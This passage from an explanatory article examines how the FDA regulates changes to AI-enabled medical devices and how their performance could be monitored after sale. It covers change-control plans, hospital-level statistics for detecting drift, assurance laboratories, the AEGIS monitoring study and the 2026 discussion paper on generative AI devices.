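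In the FDA's defence, reviewers can approve a change in advance only if they know how the manufacturer will test it. The plan for the intensive-care software had no method for checking predictions, so approving a predictor in advance would have required trusting the company to devise a suitable test later. A plan that allowed this would come close to exempting the device from review.

This defence is convincing. The limit is also looser than it first appears, because a manufacturer has to foresee the kind of change and the test for it, but not every situation in which they will be used. The skin-lesion company's plan set a minimum camera specification rather than naming the two smartphones, so phones not yet designed could meet it. Likewise, a plan can require retraining when drift is observed without identifying the cause of the drift.

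The British mammogram trial would have been a harder case, because a change to the recall threshold is difficult to test quickly and reliably. A US manufacturer could propose a plan for moving the threshold at any site where the recall rate left an agreed range, without having to predict which scanners hospitals would buy. But a higher threshold that spares healthy women a recall may also miss cancers, and it can take years to learn which of the women not recalled had the disease. The manufacturer would have to test the new threshold on older cases with known outcomes, and those images might not resemble the new ones.

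The complaint holds where the remedy is new and therefore delayed, whether it is another type of input, a different model design that nobody had planned, or a benefit discovered by accident, as with the children's shoulder scans. The FDA says it will concentrate on the parts of the device that have changed most, and some revisions to a 510(k) device's plan may qualify for a shorter type of submission. Whether the delay is a serious problem depends on how often manufacturers need changes outside their plans, and there is little evidence on that. Even the Congressional Research Service's total of authorised AI-enabled devices does not separate those with a plan from those without.

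For lifecycle oversight, a more serious weakness is that a plan permits updates without requiring them. The FDA does not consider a manufacturer to have departed from its plan if it never makes a listed change. A company could be authorised to retrain its model when accuracy falls and still leave the model as it is, subject only to the general rules on unsafe devices. The FDA also only "anticipates" that manufacturers will track safety and performance as they make updates. It asks whether they have a plan for monitoring performance in real use and, if not, why they don't need one. A PCCP can shorten the time between finding a fault and correcting it, but without monitoring the fault may go unnoticed.

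## Monitoring devices in use: who does it, and can it work

Tazbaz wrote *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (JAMA, 2025) with Haider Warraich and Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner. They argued that repeated monitoring in the places where people use a device "should be central" to the development of health AI. They also warned, in a passage that MedTech Dive quoted, that the "scale of effort" needed to keep re-evaluating models "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme". They thought that neither developers nor clinicians were fully equipped for the work, and that the FDA might need new legal powers.

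The officials were therefore calling for monitoring that they admitted nobody could yet do properly. Califf was blunter at the first meeting of the Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2024. According to the FDA transcript, he said he had "looked far and wide" and did not believe that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm once it was part of clinical care. He offered farming as a model, saying that farms produce safe food by following shared rules, without an FDA inspector on every farm every day. He left the committee to work out an equivalent for AI.

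### How much one hospital can see

Part of the difficulty is that one hospital may see too few cancers to measure a device's sensitivity precisely. Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 scans a year through a cancer detector, and 1% of the patients have cancer. If the software finds 90 of those 100 cases, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or about 6 percentage points either way.

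Now suppose the true sensitivity falls to 85%. The software will find about 85 of the next 100 cancers, which could also happen by chance without any fall. The hospital might investigate whenever the software finds 84 or fewer. That rule would cause a false alarm in about 4% of years, but it would miss the 5-point fall more than half the time.

Ten such hospitals together would have 1,000 cases and a margin of error of just under 2 points, so they would probably notice a 5-point fall that affected all of them. If it affected only one, the combined figure would drop by half a point, which is too little to notice. Pooling data therefore helps detect a fault in the product, but helps much less in detecting a problem at one site, such as one caused by a new scanner.

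To measure sensitivity, the hospital also has to find out which patients had cancer, which takes time. The share of scans that the software flags is available immediately and much more precise. If it flags 5% of 10,000 scans, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points. In the London mammogram trial, this rate revealed a problem within two weeks. But a steady rate is only weak reassurance, because the software could flag the same number of scans and pick the wrong ones.

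### What adverse-event reports miss

The record of adverse-event reports seems to weaken Tazbaz's claim on the AdvaMed podcast that the FDA has always monitored performance after sale. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Babic and colleagues of the FDA's database, which covered 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. That is little more than one report per device in 14 years, which could mean either that the devices were very safe or that the system missed most of the problems. Babic and colleagues judged the system "insufficient" for assessing the safety and effectiveness of AI devices, and pointed out that drift does not count as an adverse event.

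Even the harm that drift causes is hard to recognise. In the hospital above, the fall in sensitivity means about five more missed cancers a year, and each looks like the ones the software missed before. Peter Elkin, a professor of biomedical informatics on the advisory committee, said that voluntary systems catch only a small fraction of real cases, which he put at 8%, using vaccines as his example. According to the FDA transcript, he proposed that devices automatically report a random sample of their uses as well as suspected failures.

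Tazbaz's claim has some support. Diana Miller of Medtronic, who represented industry on the committee, noted that the FDA sometimes approves a high-risk device on condition that the manufacturer monitors it. Manufacturers' quality systems also include procedures for investigating complaints and correcting faults. Coleman and Pencina (2025) explain in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that the agency can also order a company to collect data on a marketed device under section 522 of the device law. But they add that the FDA has described this power as limited and has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to use it much more widely. The agency has long required monitoring of some devices, but it has never routinely measured the accuracy of the moderate-risk software that makes up most medical AI.

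### Who would do the work

Manufacturers know their models best but depend on hospitals for the records that show whether an output was right. Miller also warned that some companies cannot afford the infrastructure that monitoring requires, and that asking for too much too soon could discourage them from making these devices.

Hospitals have the patients and records needed for monitoring, but few have the statisticians. Each hospital also sees only the problems that arise in its own cases. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist on the committee, wanted monitoring to distinguish product faults from failures to train users. A manufacturer's data may not reveal poor training, and a hospital cannot repair a faulty model. RAPS reported that the committee debated whether the FDA, manufacturers or health systems should be accountable for generative AI devices.

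One proposed way around this is to set up assurance laboratories, independent bodies that would test health AI for developers and hospitals. Tazbaz co-wrote a December 2023 proposal in JAMA for a national network of them. A laboratory could hold data from many hospitals and employ specialists whom a small clinic could not hire. Apurv Soni, another committee member, suggested certified, non-profit laboratories that would give models ratings somewhat like the nutrition labels on food.

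In an interview for Pink Sheet's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap*, which dealt mainly with AI in drug development, Tazbaz acknowledged that the FDA had no authority to regulate the proposed laboratories. The agency therefore could not discipline a laboratory that used poor data or was lenient with a paying client. It could presumably examine a laboratory's results when a manufacturer included them in a marketing submission, but that would not help a hospital relying on a certificate for a device already in use. A laboratory that tests a model once, on pooled records, would also miss later changes at a single hospital.

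Laboratories would still need data. Tazbaz told the committee that he used to design data centres and that no single organisation would pay to gather the country's health records in one place. He preferred federation, in which the records stay where they are and outsiders get controlled access, and said the FDA had tried this with the Department of Veterans Affairs. He thought the technology was fairly easy and that the harder problems were money, privacy and trust. Miller replied that for companies the problem was often "a matter of legality", since privacy laws differ from state to state. Soni added that hospitals that contribute to shared datasets often get no results back.

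In a proposal published by the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, Coleman and Pencina call for less monitoring, limited to devices that have unpredictable outputs and could do meaningful harm. For some of these devices, hospitals would periodically rerun the manufacturer's original test data to check that the results were still acceptable, and would do so less often if the device proved stable. For devices whose unpredictability is built into the model, hospitals would collect data on errors and outcomes through their electronic records. A shared registry would compare results across hospitals and alert the manufacturer and the FDA to problems, without passing on individual patients' records.

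Participation would be voluntary. The authors expect manufacturers to join for fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputations, though a record of falling accuracy could also help a plaintiff. The authors also argue that the scheme would be much cheaper than creating new, independent testing regimes, and cost is a fair objection to assurance laboratories.

The scheme's bigger weakness is which devices it targets. Coleman and Pencina define unpredictability as giving different outputs for identical inputs. A locked mammogram reader always gives the same output for the same input, so it seems to fall outside the scheme, even though new scanners can make its results less accurate. Rerunning the original test data would not reveal this problem, because a locked model gets the same score every time. Coleman and Pencina do allow for extra tests on a hospital's own data, and those would be the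 most important tests for locked models.

### A trial of automated monitoring

Software could take over some of the work. AEGIS, which Afdideh and colleagues developed mainly at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, is a set of programmed rules that a manufacturer could run alongside a change plan. Each time the developer retrains a model, AEGIS issues one of four decisions on the new version: approve, approve with conditions, send for clinical review, or reject. It separately raises an alarm if the version already in use appears to be at risk.

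The team first tested AEGIS on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using the records of 20,336 intensive-care patients. AEGIS approved the model in all five rounds of new data from the same hospital, and approved it conditionally when data came from a second hospital. It sent a later version for clinical review because sensitivity had fallen 2.1 points below the original model's, and the limit was 1.5 points. When the researchers then retrained the model on badly corrupted data, its sensitivity fell to 43%, and AEGIS rejected it and raised an alarm. The researchers had designed the later rounds to trigger particular decisions, so these results show only that the rules work as written.

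A separate test used real differences between two hospitals. The researchers checked whether AEGIS's drift score could tell batches of patients from the first hospital apart from batches from the second. The score compares new patients' measurements with those of earlier patients, so it can be calculated without knowing who developed sepsis.

| Patients in each batch | How well the score separated the hospitals (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | Batches from the second hospital flagged at the preset threshold |
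|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% |

That threshold produced no false alarms. But a hospital would need about 500 patients before the warning became reliable, which could take a small intensive-care unit many months. The score separated the hospitals perfectly with only 100 patients, so a lower threshold might have given an earlier warning. The score never reached the much higher drift threshold for the alarm, even though the patients came from a different hospital.

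In the second demonstration, on software that outlines brain tumours on scans, AEGIS approved five of 12 retrained versions. It rejected the eighth version, which did better than the seventh on the newest scans but worse on a fixed set of test cases, so a company that looked only at recent scans would have thought the model was improving.

Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that they used old records and simple models that were not meant for patients, and that their thresholds were illustrative. The drift score detects changes in patients' measurements but not in what those measurements mean, which might change if a new treatment altered which patients developed sepsis. AEGIS makes decisions more consistent, but it assumes that experts have labelled the new cases correctly, and the study did not measure how much staff time the labelling would take.

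### Generative AI makes it harder

Generative AI creates text, images or other content, and it can give different answers to the same question. The FDA briefing paper for the committee explained why such products are hard to regulate. Users may type almost anything, so they will enter combinations that the developer never tested. Many products also rely on a foundation model, a general-purpose model usually built by another company. That model may change often and may not itself be a medical device.

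Tazbaz told an industry conference in October 2024 that generative AI was "a completely different type of product". The FDA had not yet received any applications for such devices. According to MedTech Dive, he said the agency had to start thinking about oversight after sale "given the fact that it adapts". On the first day of the November meeting, he raised the problem of checking that a model performs consistently across many sites, where patients and data differ. After hearing a long list of problems that day, he asked the committee for priorities on the second.

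The members gave Tazbaz another long list of suggestions. Ami Bhatt, who chaired the meeting, included in her summary a cheap central system for reporting errors, checks of whether local patients resemble the training data, and a new submission to the FDA if the underlying foundation model changes massively. Members also wanted AI-generated text in medical records to be marked. Thomas Radman of the National Institutes of Health explained that later models might otherwise train on earlier models' output and repeat their mistakes. Elkin remarked that Tazbaz would then have to put it all into regulation, but Tazbaz left the FDA ten weeks after the meeting.

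The committee's members had not agreed on how much new regulation was necessary, and outside groups also disagreed. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that AdvaMed argued the FDA's existing powers before and after sale were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

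### From the January 2025 draft to the 2026 discussion paper

The last major document of Tazbaz's tenure was a 67-page draft guidance on AI devices, issued on 6 January 2025. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, quoted the agency as saying that the guidance, if finalised, would be the first to give comprehensive recommendations for the whole life of these products. The draft advised companies on how and when to describe their performance monitoring plans in marketing submissions. Such a plan sets out how the company will gather data from real use, and how it will detect and respond to a decline in performance.

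This was a real improvement on the change-plan guidance, because reviewers could question a weak monitoring plan before the device went on sale. But as guidance, it could only make recommendations. It also left the hospitals' side of the problem unchanged, because a company's plan cannot oblige a hospital to share its records.

Later in 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Malek's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the topics, including which measures and data sources to use and what should trigger a reassessment. The FDA was asking these basic questions even though it had been proposing such monitoring since 2019.

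By August 2026 Rick Abramson, a physician, was running Tazbaz's former office, and the FDA had an acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas. Michelle Tarver still led the device center, as she had during Tazbaz's last months. On 18 August the office published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which FDA (2026) presented as part of the Trump administration's effort to bring new products to market faster. Tazbaz's successors produced the paper, but it deals with problems he had put to the committee. On the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and leaves open whether its ideas would require new legal powers.

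The main idea is to assess these devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, who pass exams, practise under supervision and face later checks. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes how this might work. A device would first take standard tests of its clinical knowledge and safety. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice, for instance by running the device on real patients without letting it affect their care. The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. After release, the company might repeat the tests, have clinicians review a sample of outputs and watch for declining performance.

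The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for this monitoring. The best reason to do so is that testing every possible input and output may be impractical, which Eglovitch (2026) reported as the agency's view in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. If so, a longer review would delay the product without showing how it behaves, and only experience in use could show that.

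Lenz doubts that the FDA will accept data collected after sale in place of some evidence before sale. The agency has offered to do this for other devices, but in her experience it has been reluctant to follow through. She also notes that the paper doesn't explain how a company should set pass marks for a device whose answers vary. The company would need them for both testing before sale and monitoring afterwards.

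A more basic objection to the bargain is that the FDA can be surer of testing before sale than of monitoring afterwards. The agency can refuse to authorise a device until it has seen the test results. Once the device is on sale, the agency would be relying on monitoring that, according to Califf, no American health system was able to do in 2024. The bargain seems reasonable for a device that gives general information under a doctor's supervision, where mistakes are likely to be minor and someone can catch them. It is much harder to defend for a device that acts on its own in an emergency, at least until the monitoring has been shown to work.

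According to MedTech Dive, the paper gives manufacturers the main responsibility for monitoring and raises possible roles for hospitals and insurers. The law firm Arnold & Porter's note *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA is considering independent third parties for testing and assessment. Using them would bring back something close to the assurance laboratory, along with the question of who would oversee it.

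The FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, which offered a wide range of conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported sorting devices by independence and potential harm. The Chamber, which represents device makers and AI companies among others, warned that a badly judged framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. It also asked the agency to consider hospitals' experience and what is feasible for them. A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance.
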